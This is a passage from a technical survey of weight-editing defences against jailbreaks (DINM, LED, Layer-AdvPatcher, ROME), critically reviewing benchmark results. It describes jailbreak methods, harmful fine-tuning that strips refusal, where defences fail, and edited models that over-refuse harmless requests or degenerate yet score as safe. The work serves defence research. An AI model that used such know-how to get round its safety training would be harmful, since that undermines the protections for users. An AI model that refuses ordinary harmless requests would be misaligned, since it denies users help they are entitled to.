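P is the original model and P′ the edited one, x is the harmful prompt, y_safe the safe answer, and q the harmless text. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms of the loss. The first term makes the safe answer more probable, as supervised fine-tuning would. The second is a KL penalty on the harmless text. The unsafe answer does not appear in the loss, because DINM uses it only to find the layer.

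Editing W_V for one harmful prompt also changes the output for any other prompt, harmful or not, that activates the same rows. Suppose W_V has two rows, (−1, 2) and (0, 3), and the harmful prompt produces the activations 1 and 0, so the layer's output is (−1, 2). A training step changes each row in proportion to its activation, so it might change the first row to (0, 1.5) and leave the second as it is. The output for the harmful prompt then becomes (0, 1.5). For another prompt with activations of 0.5 and 1, the output changes from (−0.5, 4) to (0, 3.75).

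This spreading lets one example protect against other jailbreaks, but it can also damage harmless answers. The KL penalty counters the damage only on the harmless text used to compute it. In one SafeEdit item, that text is an apology to a customer for a late order.

### The SafeEdit benchmark

Wang and colleagues built the SafeEdit benchmark to test how far an edit generalises. It combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 jailbreak templates, which are fixed texts with a slot for the question. It has 4,050 items for training, 2,700 for validation and 1,350 for testing. GPT-4 wrote the questions and the safe answers, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the unsafe ones. A classifier trained on human labels marks each of the edited model's answers as safe or unsafe.

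Some test questions are not clearly harmful, such as a request for the most groundbreaking adult films and another for a list of adult film unions. Many people would expect an assistant to answer these.

SafeEdit reports the share of safe answers, so higher is better, unlike with an attack success rate. It tests the edited model on the prompt used for the edit and on four variations. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, give the full breakdown for Llama 2 7B Chat:

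| Test prompt | Safe answers before | Safe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt used for the edit | 44.44% | 96.02% |
| Same question, no jailbreak | 84.30% | 95.58% |
| Same question, different template | 22.00% | 77.28% |
| Different question, same template | 46.59% | 96.55% |
| Different question and template | 21.15% | 77.54% |
| Average of the four variations | 43.51% | 86.74% |

The edited model did just as well on new questions, but about 19 percentage points worse with new templates. The new templates were harder even before the edit, but the edit also removed a smaller share of the unsafe answers, about 71% compared with 94% when the template stayed the same. The model therefore seems to have learned more from the edit about the style of the jailbreak than about the subject of the question, though much of the effect carried over to other styles.

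On Mistral 7B, a base model, Wang and colleagues report a larger gain in the same average, from 47.30% to 96.84%. Both models became somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. Llama 2's score for general knowledge questions fell from 55.15 to 53.37, and its summarization score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell from 22.29 to 20.22.

These averages, including the 86.74%, cover many edited models. For each test item, the procedure starts again from the original weights, makes one edit, tests the edited model on prompts related to the one it just learned from, and then discards it. Someone who wants to release a safer model needs a single set of weights that stays safe on all prompts.

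Wang and colleagues found that DINM could rival DPO while learning from one example, which would greatly reduce the data and computing time needed. But DPO trains once on many preference pairs and produces one model for all the test prompts, whereas DINM made a new edit for each test item. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same set of harmful prompts and then test one model from each.

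### How much the added sentence contributes

DINM also adds a fixed sentence about safety to every query. An ablation, in which Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, allows a rough estimate of how much this sentence does. The figures are for Mistral 7B:

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 47.30% | 71.64% |
| Edited weights | 80.33% | 96.55% |

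The 47.30% comes from the main results, where the full method scored 96.84% instead of 96.55%, a negligible difference.

The sentence alone raised the share of safe answers by 24 points, the edit alone by 33, and the two together by 49. Their effects overlap, since 24 and 33 sum to more than 49, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. The edit added 25 points when the sentence was already present and 33 when it was not, so it accounts for about half to two thirds of the combined improvement.

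The sentence adds almost no overhead, but the operator supplies it in the prompt while the system runs, so it is not part of the weights. Anyone who downloads the edited model can leave it out, which raises the rate of unsafe answers from about 3% to 20%. The headline result therefore reflects both the edit and the modified prompt, and 80.33% is the better figure for the edit alone.

### Does the edit erase a harmful region?

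Wang and colleagues argue that DPO only bypasses the harmful part of the network, while DINM permanently changes it.

They tested this with a linear probe, following *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. The probe is a simple classifier that learns to separate toxic text from harmless text using the model's hidden states. The direction it learns can then be used to measure how toxic a layer's weights are. DPO shifted the hidden states entering the toxic layer but left the layer's own toxicity almost unchanged. DINM did not shift those hidden states, and it reduced the layer's toxicity by 2.72%.

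Half of this contrast follows from the design. DINM changes nothing before the matrix it edits, so the input to that matrix stays the same for the same text. The evidence for erasure is therefore the 2.72% drop in toxicity, which is small compared with the change in behaviour. On Mistral, the full method cut unsafe answers from 52.7% to 3.2%. The toxic layer remains about 97% as toxic as before, so little has been erased, although a slight change in weights can have a large effect on the output. Wang and colleagues themselves call the mechanism hypothetical.

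The edit might instead push the model strongly towards refusal and leave its ability to write the harmful answer intact. The loss fits this explanation at least as well, since it rewards the safe answer and has no term for the unsafe one. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking how easily the harmful answers return, for example after a little further training on harmless text.

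More recent work has also complicated the account of DPO. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons, each defined as one row of the second feed-forward matrix together with the activation that scales it. In each of four models, they selected the 256 neurons that pointed most strongly in the toxic direction. They set these neurons' activations to their post-DPO averages and left the rest of the model unchanged. If DPO worked mainly by suppressing toxic neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect.

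It reproduced very little of DPO's effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, whereas DPO lowered the score to 0.241. The 256 neurons accounted for about 3% of DPO's effect in Llama, 2.5% in Gemma 2, 16.5% in Mistral and 24% in GPT-2 medium, the model used for the original account.

Yang and colleagues found that DPO shifts the activations of neurons throughout the feed-forward layers, mostly by small amounts. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the neurons contribute less to the toxic direction and the rest contribute more, for a net reduction. When they copied the shifts of all the neurons that contributed less, toxicity came close to the DPO level in Llama and Gemma and fell below it in Mistral and GPT-2. Many of these neurons already pointed opposite to the toxic direction, and DPO made them more active.

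These experiments measured offensive language in text continuations, not compliance with harmful requests, so they do not directly test DINM. They still cast doubt on its premise, because if toxicity depends on small contributions from neurons in many layers, there may be no compact harmful region to find and edit.

### Refusals and repetition that count as safe

SafeEdit's classifier checks only whether an answer is safe, so blanket refusals and degenerate output both score well. Lu and colleagues therefore also gave the original and edited models the same harmless requests and scored how similar their answers were in meaning, with 100 for identical answers.

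They also changed SafeEdit's fluency measure so that it covers answers to harmless requests. For every short phrase k in an answer, let P(k) be its share of all the phrases. Then

fluency = −Σ P(k) log₂ P(k)

An answer that repeats one phrase forever scores 0, and one with 256 equally common phrases scores 8. The results for DINM on three models were as follows:

| Model | Average defence, before → after | Similarity on harmless requests | Fluency, before → after |
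|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32.97% → 99.40% | 3.92 | 7.89 → 1.20 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 43.51% → 86.74% | 13.55 | 7.66 → 3.43 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 20.63% → 73.95% | 66.16 | 7.41 → 6.69 |

Edits that gave a stronger defence also did more damage to the model's ordinary answers. A fluency of 1.20 corresponds to an answer with only two or three equally common phrases, compared with more than 200 for the original Llama 3. In one example, a user asked what food to get for a sick girlfriend, and the edited Llama 3 apologised over and over. The near-perfect defence score of 99.40% is therefore very weak evidence of safety. The defence figures for Llama 2 match those of Wang and colleagues to two decimal places, so they may not be an independent repetition, but the similarity score is new information about that edit.

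Either over-refusal or degenerate output could produce a low similarity score. A good answer that differs from the original also scores lower, but such differences can't explain a score of 3.92. Lu and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they ran DINM with the settings from its original paper, which may have been too strong for Llama 3.

The problem barely showed up in the usual tests of general ability. Llama 3's score for knowledge questions fell only from 64.83 to 62.98, and its score for summaries from 25.81 to 25.18. This may be because the harmless requests in the similarity test came with a safety instruction, as the harmful prompt does during editing, while the standard tests probably did not. The edit may have linked refusal to that instruction.

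Lu and colleagues' method, ToxEdit, keeps both the original and the edited matrix. A linear classifier takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token as input. If it classifies the prompt as harmful, the model uses the edited matrix; otherwise, it uses the original. On Llama 3, this gave an average defence of 98.55% and a similarity of 95.36. When Lu and colleagues removed the classifier and always used the edited matrix, defence rose slightly to 99.29%, but similarity fell to 6.71. ToxEdit has no KL penalty, so this result roughly shows what this kind of edit does without one. DINM has the penalty but did no better on the same model.

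The classifier works well because it determines when the edit applies, so ToxEdit is partly a filter inside the model. The classifier also depends on its training data. With harmful and harmless prompts from other collections, the defence rate stayed close to 100%, but similarity fell to about 65.

### A re-test that counts degenerate output as failure

The most thorough independent check of DINM is by Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*. They applied DINM to six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. They use the term *pseudo-detoxification* for cases where a model gets a good safety score because it no longer produces meaningful text. In one example, the model's answer was the word "Car" repeated over and over.

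To catch these cases, they wrote a detector that flags an answer if a single token dominates it, phrases repeat through most of it, or it ends in a loop. An answer counts as a failure if it is unsafe or repetitive. The detector detects only extreme repetition, so it would miss other kinds of nonsense, and refusals of harmless requests don't count as failures.

Their first experiment used 50 SafeEdit items and a strong edit of ten steps at a learning rate of 0.0005. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Unsafe answers almost disappeared in every model, but nearly all the answers from Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral were repetitive. Only Qwen2 7B showed no noticeable degeneration.

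Fifty items are enough to establish this, because a shift from normal text to almost constant repetition can't be due to chance. But a model with no failures in 50 tests could still fail about 7% of the time, so 50 items are too few to certify a low failure rate.

Dong and colleagues then varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.001 and the number of steps from 1 to 15. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe answers and more repetition. On Mistral, high learning rates removed nearly all unsafe answers but made the text highly repetitive. At low rates, the number of unsafe answers fell gradually, then levelled off well above zero. For later experiments, the researchers chose the setting with the fewest failures for each model.

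### Adding one edit after another

A useful safety method has to handle more than one harmful prompt, so Dong and colleagues made ten edits in a row, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. After every edit, they tested the model on all ten prompts. If the edits are compatible, the number of failures should fall steadily. The table shows the chosen settings and the results.

| Model | Learning rate | Steps per edit | Effect of successive edits |
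|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0001 | 14 | Failures fell steadily |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00005 | 6 | Severe repetition |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00005 | 2 | Severe repetition |
| Ministral 8B | 0.00005 | 12 | More unsafe answers, without repetition |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0005 | 13 | Worse after more than eight edits |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0005 | 13 | Severe repetition |

The best learning rate differs tenfold between models, and the best number of steps ranges from 2 to 14. A developer would have to search for settings on each new model, which makes a method that needs only one example less appealing. The chosen settings also gave noticeably different results when Dong and colleagues moved from the prompts used for tuning to a different set in the same language.

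This experiment used only ten prompts, added in one random order. A difference of one or two failures between models means nothing at this scale, and another order might have produced a different curve. The evidence against DINM is still stronger than the evidence for it. Dong and colleagues point out that a robust method should not depend on the order of the edits, so a clear breakdown in even one order counts against DINM. Llama 2's steady improvement is only one favourable case, and its final test used the same ten prompts as the edits, so it does not show that the model became safer on other prompts.

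### Other languages

Dong and colleagues also translated 100 items, 60 of them from SafeEdit, into eight languages besides English. They edited Qwen2 in each language and tested it in the same one, then repeated the tests with edits made only in English. For comparison they used FT-M, a method that fine-tunes feed-forward weights without first searching for a toxic layer. Two people checked some of the classifier's judgements by hand. The numbers of unsafe answers out of 100, according to the classifier, were:

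| Language of edit → language of test | Before editing | DINM | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | 84 | 7 | 31 |
| Chinese → Chinese | 86 | 5 | 82 |
| English → Chinese | 86 | 3 | 41 |

The human labels agreed with the classifier on at least 95% of the answers. In English, DINM gave 7 unsafe answers out of 100 (95% interval about 3% to 14%) and FT-M gave 31 (about 23% to 41%), so DINM was clearly better on this model. The choice of layer may not be the reason, since the two methods also used different learning rates and numbers of steps. DINM's three results are too close to rank, but an edit in English evidently also worked on Chinese prompts.

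Unlike Qwen2, most of the models gained little safety in other languages from an edit in English, and even edits made in the language of the test lost much of their effect, particularly in Bengali and Hindi. In some languages, Ministral was less safe after the edit than before it.

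## LED: training early layers to change what later layers predict

DINM edits the layer in which a model represents a safe and a harmful answer most differently. LED, the method Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) present in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, trains earlier layers until those near the end of the model predict a refusal. It does not edit the layers that favour the harmful answer. The researchers considered it impractical to remove all harmful knowledge from a layer, because nobody can list every prompt that might bring it out.

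Zhao and colleagues tested a single edited model against every attack, whereas the DINM tests used a fresh edit for each item. LED is based on the claim that refusal depends mainly on a few early layers, called the *safety layers*. The edit greatly reduced attack success in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but the evidence for the claim about early layers is much weaker.

### Removing layers to find the ones refusal needs

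Because each layer adds to the hidden state, a model can often still write sensible text when researchers remove one layer and pass the hidden state straight to the next. LED starts with a model that refuses a harmful request and removes one layer, then two in a row, then three, up to half of the model. It repeats this from every starting point except layer 0, the first. Whenever the shortened model gives a harmful answer, LED adds one to the count for each removed layer. The layers with the highest counts over all requests are the safety layers.

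Suppose a model complies when layers 3–5, 4–5 or 4–6 are missing. Layers 4 and 5 appear in all three ranges, and layers 3 and 6 appear in one each, so the procedure would pick layers 4 and 5.

Zhao and colleagues tried this with 100 AdvBench requests on Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. Removing layers made all four models much more likely to comply, and the counts were highest in the early layers. Mistral and Vicuna often comply with harmful requests even with no layers removed, so the researchers added an instruction telling them to be safe. Some of the layers found in those two models may be needed to follow that instruction.

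Removing an early layer can also damage the model's understanding of the request. Llama 2 7B complied with one request without layers 3–5, but its answer became muddled without layer 6 as well. The judge did not always detect such damage, and counted as a success an answer about siphoning petrol that told the user to fill up at a petrol station. A high count shows that refusal depends on a layer, but that layer may only supply the general understanding that later layers need to recognise harm.

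### Decoding the later layers

The second step looks for layers that favour the harmful answer, using 500 jailbreak prompts. LED takes the hidden state after each layer and applies the calculation that normally turns the last hidden state into token probabilities. The result is a rough guess at what the model would write if it stopped there. Each layer then gets a toxic score:

T(h_l) = v_l(t_toxic) / max(v_l)

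Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, and v_l(t_toxic) is the probability that state gives to the first token of the complete model's harmful answer. The denominator is the probability of the layer's most likely token. If a layer gives 0.6 to "Sorry" and 0.4 to "Sure", and the complete model writes "Sure", the score is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. LED treats any layer with an average score above 0.5 as toxic and makes it a target for training.

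Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B both have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and the target layers in both were 29 to 31. If the model always writes its most probable token, the final layer's score is 1 by definition, so that layer is bound to qualify. The layers just before it have little left to add, so they would probably score highly even on harmless text such as a recipe. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a layer has anything to do with harm in particular.

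The paper's appendix gives a different rule. It divides the probability of the layer's most likely refusal token by that of its most likely token overall, and selects layers where the ratio is below 0.5. In the example, the ratio is 0.6/0.6 = 1, so this rule would exclude a layer that the first rule selects. The paper does not make clear which rule produced the published targets.

### Training one group of layers through another

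For Mistral, LED edits the five layers with the highest counts, 2 to 6, and also layers 13 to 15, which had contributed little to refusal. For Llama 2 it edits layers 4 to 6 and 13 to 15. Zhao and colleagues added the middle layers to involve more of the model in refusing. The loss for each target layer t is

L_edit = −log P(y_safe | x, h_t)

where x is a harmful request, y_safe is a safe answer, and the probability comes from decoding the target layer's hidden state.

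Ordinary fine-tuning computes the loss only from the last layer's prediction. Suppose the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.8 after layer 31, 0.5 after layer 30 and 0.2 after layer 29. The loss at layer 31 is 0.22, which leaves little to correct. LED also uses the losses at layers 30 and 29, which are 0.69 and 1.61, so it keeps changing the early layers until the refusal is likely at layer 29. The weights of the target layers stay the same, but those layers receive different hidden states.

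The training data were 200 harmful requests from a 2023 competition, each paired with a safe answer. Zhao and colleagues say that LED needs no adversarial examples. The training pairs contain none, but the researchers used the 500 jailbreak prompts to choose the target layers.

| | DINM | LED |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a toxic layer | Largest distance between hidden states for a safe and an unsafe answer | High probability for the harmful token |
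| Layers it edits | The toxic layer itself | Safety layers and some middle layers |
| Training data | One example per edit | 200 requests with safe answers |
| Protection for harmless answers | KL penalty | None in the loss |

LED's test tends to favour late layers because they come close to the final prediction. DINM's test also tends to favour late layers, and the bias matters more there because DINM edits the layer its test finds.

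### Results on Mistral and Llama 2

The table mainly compares LED with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. It also includes self-examination, a runtime filter in which the model checks its own answer and replaces it with a refusal if it classifies the answer as harmful. The figures are attack success rates.

| Attack | Mistral, no defence | Mistral, LoRA | Mistral, self-examination | Mistral, LED | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, LED |
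|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 64.8% | 32.1% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG (optimised wording) | 100% | 34.2% | 11.5% | 10.9% | 43.3% | 0% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 85.0% | 34.6% | 9.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 100% | 58.8% | 8.7% | 11.2% | 26.5% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer (varied templates) | 100% | 39.6% | 29.2% | 13.4% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepInception (fiction) | 100% | 71.0% | 60.3% | 13.1% | 8.7% | 0.9% |

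On Mistral, the five jailbreaks succeeded 85–100% of the time before the edit and 8.1–13.4% after it. With LoRA trained on the same data, they succeeded 34.2–71.0% of the time. The edit slightly reduced general quality, lowering the MT-Bench score from 7.26 to 7.08 out of 10 on Mistral and from 6.55 to 6.48 on Llama 2. Neither MT-Bench nor the paper's other quality test, Just-Eval, measures over-refusal.

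LED and LoRA differed in several ways at once, including which layers they changed and whether the loss covered layers before the last. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the loss mattered most. Their finding that LoRA did little when restricted to the safety layers, except against GPTFuzzer, supports this. A version of LED with only the final layer as its target would have been a cleaner test, but they don't report one. LoRA improved considerably with more data, but did not catch up with LED.

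The self-examination filter did slightly better than LED against AutoDAN on Mistral and almost as well against GCG and PAIR. It failed mostly on DeepInception, which elicits long fictional answers that are hard to classify. The filter improved against every attack when the edited model, rather than the original model, judged the answers.

### Did the attacks run against the edited model?

The paper does not say whether the researchers ran the attacks again after the edit, but they probably generated the prompts against the undefended model and replayed them against each defence. This would explain the results for a rival defence, a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts made of improbable text. The filter stopped GCG on Llama 2 completely, but the other four jailbreaks had exactly the same success rates as with no defence (2.1%, 26.5%, 23.5% and 8.7%). An attack such as PAIR involves chance,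 so a second run would rarely give an identical result. Replaying stored prompts would give the same result, because the filter lets fluent text through unchanged.

This would make it a static test, and the CHASE results showed how much testing with stored prompts can miss. LED's figures are good evidence that the edit blocks prompts that used to work, but they provide little evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who starts afresh on the edited weights.

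### Does it matter which layers LED edits?

Zhao and colleagues also edited other sets of layers in Mistral:

| Layers edited | PAIR | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | DeepInception | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 12.3% | 17.7% | 13.3% | 39.9% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 19.0% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 43.0% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 78.4% | 78.8% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 9.4% | 13.4% | 6.64 |
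| 2–6 and 13–15 | 8.1% | 11.2% | 13.4% | 13.1% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 13.4% | 24.6% | 26.7% | 32.7% | 6.78 |

The LED paper takes the weak result for layer 26 as confirmation that early layers are crucial. But editing only layer 13, which is not a safety layer, cut PAIR's success rate from 85.0% to 19.0%, compared with 12.3% for layer 4. Averaged over the four attacks, editing layer 13 reduced the success rate 94% as much as editing layer 4 did, with less loss of quality.

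The results also fit a simpler explanation, that an edit works if enough layers come after it. Fifteen layers lie between layer 13 and the first target, but only two lie between layer 26 and that target. Editing eight layers picked without regard to their counts would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include this control.

Editing layers 2–6 and 26–28 together gave worse protection than editing layer 4 alone against three of the four attacks, so the effects of separate edits do not simply add up. Editing layers 2–9 gave the lowest success rates for three attacks but also made the model too sensitive to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, although the paper gives no over-refusal rate for any version.

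### Layer-AdvPatcher: unlearning agreement in late layers

In *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025) edit the late layers themselves. Their method, Layer-AdvPatcher, relies on the observation that harmful answers tend to begin with an affirmative word. It scores each layer by

S(l) = (1/N) Σ_j Σ_t P_l(t | x_j)

where x₁ to x_N are harmful prompts and t runs through a list of words such as "sure" and "yes". If a layer gives these words a total probability of 0.4 after one prompt and 0.2 after another, its score is 0.3.

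The score peaked at layer 28 in Mistral and at layers 21–24 in Llama 2. The method edits layers 29–30 in Mistral, close to the peak, but layers 30–31 in Llama 2, well past it.

The developers first use the highest-scoring layer to generate a varied set of harmful answers, and then train the chosen layers to *unlearn* them. The loss is

L = L_forget + λ L_random + β L_keep

L_forget is the log-probability of the harmful answers, so lowering it makes them less likely. L_random trains the model to answer harmful prompts with unrelated harmless output, L_keep is a KL penalty on harmless data, and λ and β weight the terms. DINM and LED have no term like L_forget, since they only make the safe answer more probable.

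The results on Mistral depend on the measure:

| Test | Attack success, before → after | Harmfulness score (1–5), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench requests | 5.77% → 7.69% | 3.14 → 2.43 |
| HEx-PHI requests | 17.24% → 23.79% | 3.00 → 2.59 |
| GCG | 41.35% → 58.65% | 3.88 → 3.22 |
| PAIR | 62.50% → 75.00% | 4.42 → 3.65 |
| DeepInception | 100% → 98% | 4.22 → 4.26 |

After the edit, attacks succeeded more often in four of the five tests, but the answers in those four were less harmful on average. The edit may have made harmful answers milder without turning them into refusals. But the two measures disagreed even before the edit, when answers to AdvBench requests averaged 3.14 for harmfulness and less than 6% of them counted as successes. On Llama 2, attack success fell slightly for GCG (14.42% to 13.46%) and PAIR (38.64% to 34.09%) and rose for DeepInception (62% to 70%). General answer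 quality barely changed in Mistral and rose a little in Llama 2.

These weak results agree with LED's finding that editing late layers achieves little, although Layer-AdvPatcher also uses a different loss. More varied harmful data made the edit more effective at layer 27 but less effective at layer 28.

The same experiments also qualify LED's comparison with self-examination. With the self-examination filter, Llama 2's average quality score on Just-Eval fell from 4.44 to 1.69 out of 5, probably because the filter rejected many harmless answers. Its low attack success rates on Llama 2 may therefore have come with a large loss of quality, which Zhao and colleagues did not report. On Mistral, the filter did not reduce quality.

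### Where other methods place safety

If refusal had a fixed place in a model, different ways of looking for it should lead to the same layers. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) searched the weights directly. They took pairs of models with the same design, only one of which had safety training, and copied weights from the safety-trained model into the other. Then they counted how often the altered model refused harmful requests that only the safety-trained model had refused at the start.

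In a 28-layer model based on Qwen, copying all the feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals out of 100, and copying all the attention weights produced 8. Copying the feed-forward weights also caused over-refusal, with the model refusing 33 out of 100 harmless requests.

Zong and colleagues then copied feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that helped most. Layers 8–11 were chosen first in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of requests, but the margins were small. In the pair based on Llama 3.1, copying only those layers produced at most 2 refusals out of 30. On one set of requests, no single block produced any refusals, so a tie-break decided the order. In the larger test of the Qwen-based pair, copying layers 8–11 produced 13 refusals out of 100, and copying layers 20–23 produced 11.

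With attention and feed-forward weights together, the first five, middle five and last five layers of the Qwen-based model each produced 8 refusals out of 100, while the first half produced 24 and the second half 44. In the Llama pair, the first half produced more refusals than the second, with 18 against none on one set of 30 requests. Refusal seems to need many layers working together, and which half matters more depends on the model.

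Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on harmless reasoning data, which made the models comply with more harmful requests. The researchers then looked for layers whose hidden states had changed more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. *AnchorRep* (2026) and *TERM* (2026) compared the effects of intervening at different depths.

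| Work | Model | Layers important for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Mistral 7B (32 layers) | 2–6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | 4–6 |
| Zong and colleagues | Qwen-based 7B (28 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 8–11 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B (36 layers) | 20–26 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) | 15–19 |
| *AnchorRep* | Mistral 7B (32 layers) | About 16 |
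| *TERM* | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 12, 16 or 24 |

Some of this disagreement is expected, because the methods test for different things. One layer may represent whether a prompt is harmful, while another determines whether the model refuses. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that after the reasoning training, a simple classifier could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with an accuracy of 0.98, but the hidden states no longer predicted whether the model would refuse.

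Depth affects side effects as well as protection. In *AnchorRep*, intervening at half depth worked on Mistral, but intervening at 43–47% of the depth made the model unusable. In *TERM*, interventions at each of the three depths stopped 94–99% of attacks on average, but over-refusal ranged from 1.2% to 11.2%. A successful edit at one depth is therefore poor evidence that safety is located there. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) likewise found that the layer most sensitive to disturbance was often not much more sensitive than the next two.

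The region that a method finds can also depend on its data. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran published methods on ten sets of harmful requests and measured how far the resulting regions overlapped:

IoU = (weights in all ten regions) / (weights in at least one region)

Two regions of 100 weights each, with 60 in common, would have an IoU of 60/140 = 0.43. Most results for ten regions were between 0.28 and 0.72, though one method scored 0.01 on Mistral. Scores in that range are well above chance for methods that select a small share of the weights, especially since a weight had to be in all ten regions to count as shared. But the overlap shrank when the researchers excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary requests, falling from 0.62 to 0.16 for one method on Llama 2.

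They also tested a method, different from LED's, that looks for whole layers. Its first stage consistently found middle layers where models begin to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They could not reproduce its second stage, which is meant to narrow these down to the exact safety layers.

Layers may also be the wrong unit. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) sort attention heads, which operate in parallel within a layer, by how differently they respond to harmful and safe answers. The heads fall into two groups of about equal size, which gives little support to the idea of a compact safety region.

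### Protecting the located layers from later fine-tuning

Even a correctly located region may be hard to defend. When Zhu and colleagues penalised harmful changes in the layers they had identified, changes appeared in other layers, so they had to extend the penalty. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) studies this problem in detail. It considers attackers who fine-tune a model on harmful examples, so its results do not measure resistance to jailbreak prompts. The results are still relevant to whether a developer who finds the layers involved in refusal then knows where to intervene.

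The researchers fine-tuned six models from four families on 100 harmful examples each, after which the models almost never refused. They then ran each fine-tuned model with one layer's hidden states replaced by those of the original model. In Llama 3.1 8B, this restored almost no refusals at layer 12 but most of them at layer 15.

Protecting the layers up to that point did not preserve refusal. When the researchers froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the fine-tuning on the other 14, Llama still refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92–96% originally, and the recovery point moved to layer 27 or 28. The other five models also stopped refusing. The researchers also tried freezing the layers published for the method whose second stage Li and colleagues could not reproduce. Refusal stayed between 0% and 19% on four models, no better than with the same number of layers frozen elsewhere.

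Freezing still had some benefit. Among 1,800 answers from the six models with frozen layers, 30% contained no standard refusal but were safe according to a classifier, compared with 7% without freezing. Many of these restated the request and called it illegal or unethical. Freezing also worked against small amounts of harmful data. With five harmful examples, Llama still refused 91–96% of harmful requests, but with 25 its refusal rate collapsed. A company that offers fine-tuning could therefore use freezing to protect against accidental contamination, but not against a customer who decides how much harmful data to include.

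Lee and colleagues also tested a repair that removes the largest components of the harmful weight change. It restored refusal on four models but failed on Llama when the attacker knew about the repair. They use the results from both defences to derive five checks for any method that relies on locating a behaviour. The last column applies these checks to the published tests of LED.

| Check | Result for the fine-tuning defences | LED |
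|---|---|---|
| Tell the attacker about the defence | Refusal fell to 0% for both | Probably tested with stored prompts |
| Report the range in which it works | Freezing held at 5 harmful examples and failed by 100 | Two models, with one final setting for each |
| Score harmless requests | One repair gave 98% refusal but 66% over-refusal | Quality scores, but no over-refusal rate |
| Compare with a matched control | Against adaptive attackers, one repair did no better than simply shrinking the weight change | Layer 13 did almost as well as layer 4; no control with arbitrarily chosen layers |
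| Give the defender a warning sign | A detector caught 3 of 14 failed repairs | None reported |

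## DELMAN and EVA: computing the weight change directly

DINM and LED choose layers and then train them by gradient descent. *DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) instead specifies what a layer should output when it processes a particular harmful word, then calculates the new weights with a formula from research on correcting facts in language models. This is quick and limits the effect on other inputs, but it needs a specific input to link to the new output, and harmful requests don't have to contain any particular word.

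### A feed-forward matrix as a store of keys and values

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts of the layers mattered much more than the attention parts.

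Meng and colleagues treat the activations inside the feed-forward part as a *key* k. The second feed-forward matrix, W, maps this key to the output Wk, the *value* stored under it. For "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject and the value encodes what the model knows about it. To change a fact, they find the subject's key k\*, find a value v\* that would make the model give the new answer, and change W so that it returns v\* for k\*.

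Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), gets k\* by averaging the activations over short texts that end with the subject's name. It finds v\* by gradient descent with the weights frozen. The new matrix is then

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The term v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the desired output and the current one. The columns of K are the keys of ordinary text, and C = KKᵀ summarizes which directions those keys lie in. The factor (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ determines how strongly each input triggers the change, and the denominator scales the change so that it applies in full to k\*. The resulting matrix disturbs the outputs for ordinary keys less than any other matrix that maps k\* exactly to v\*.

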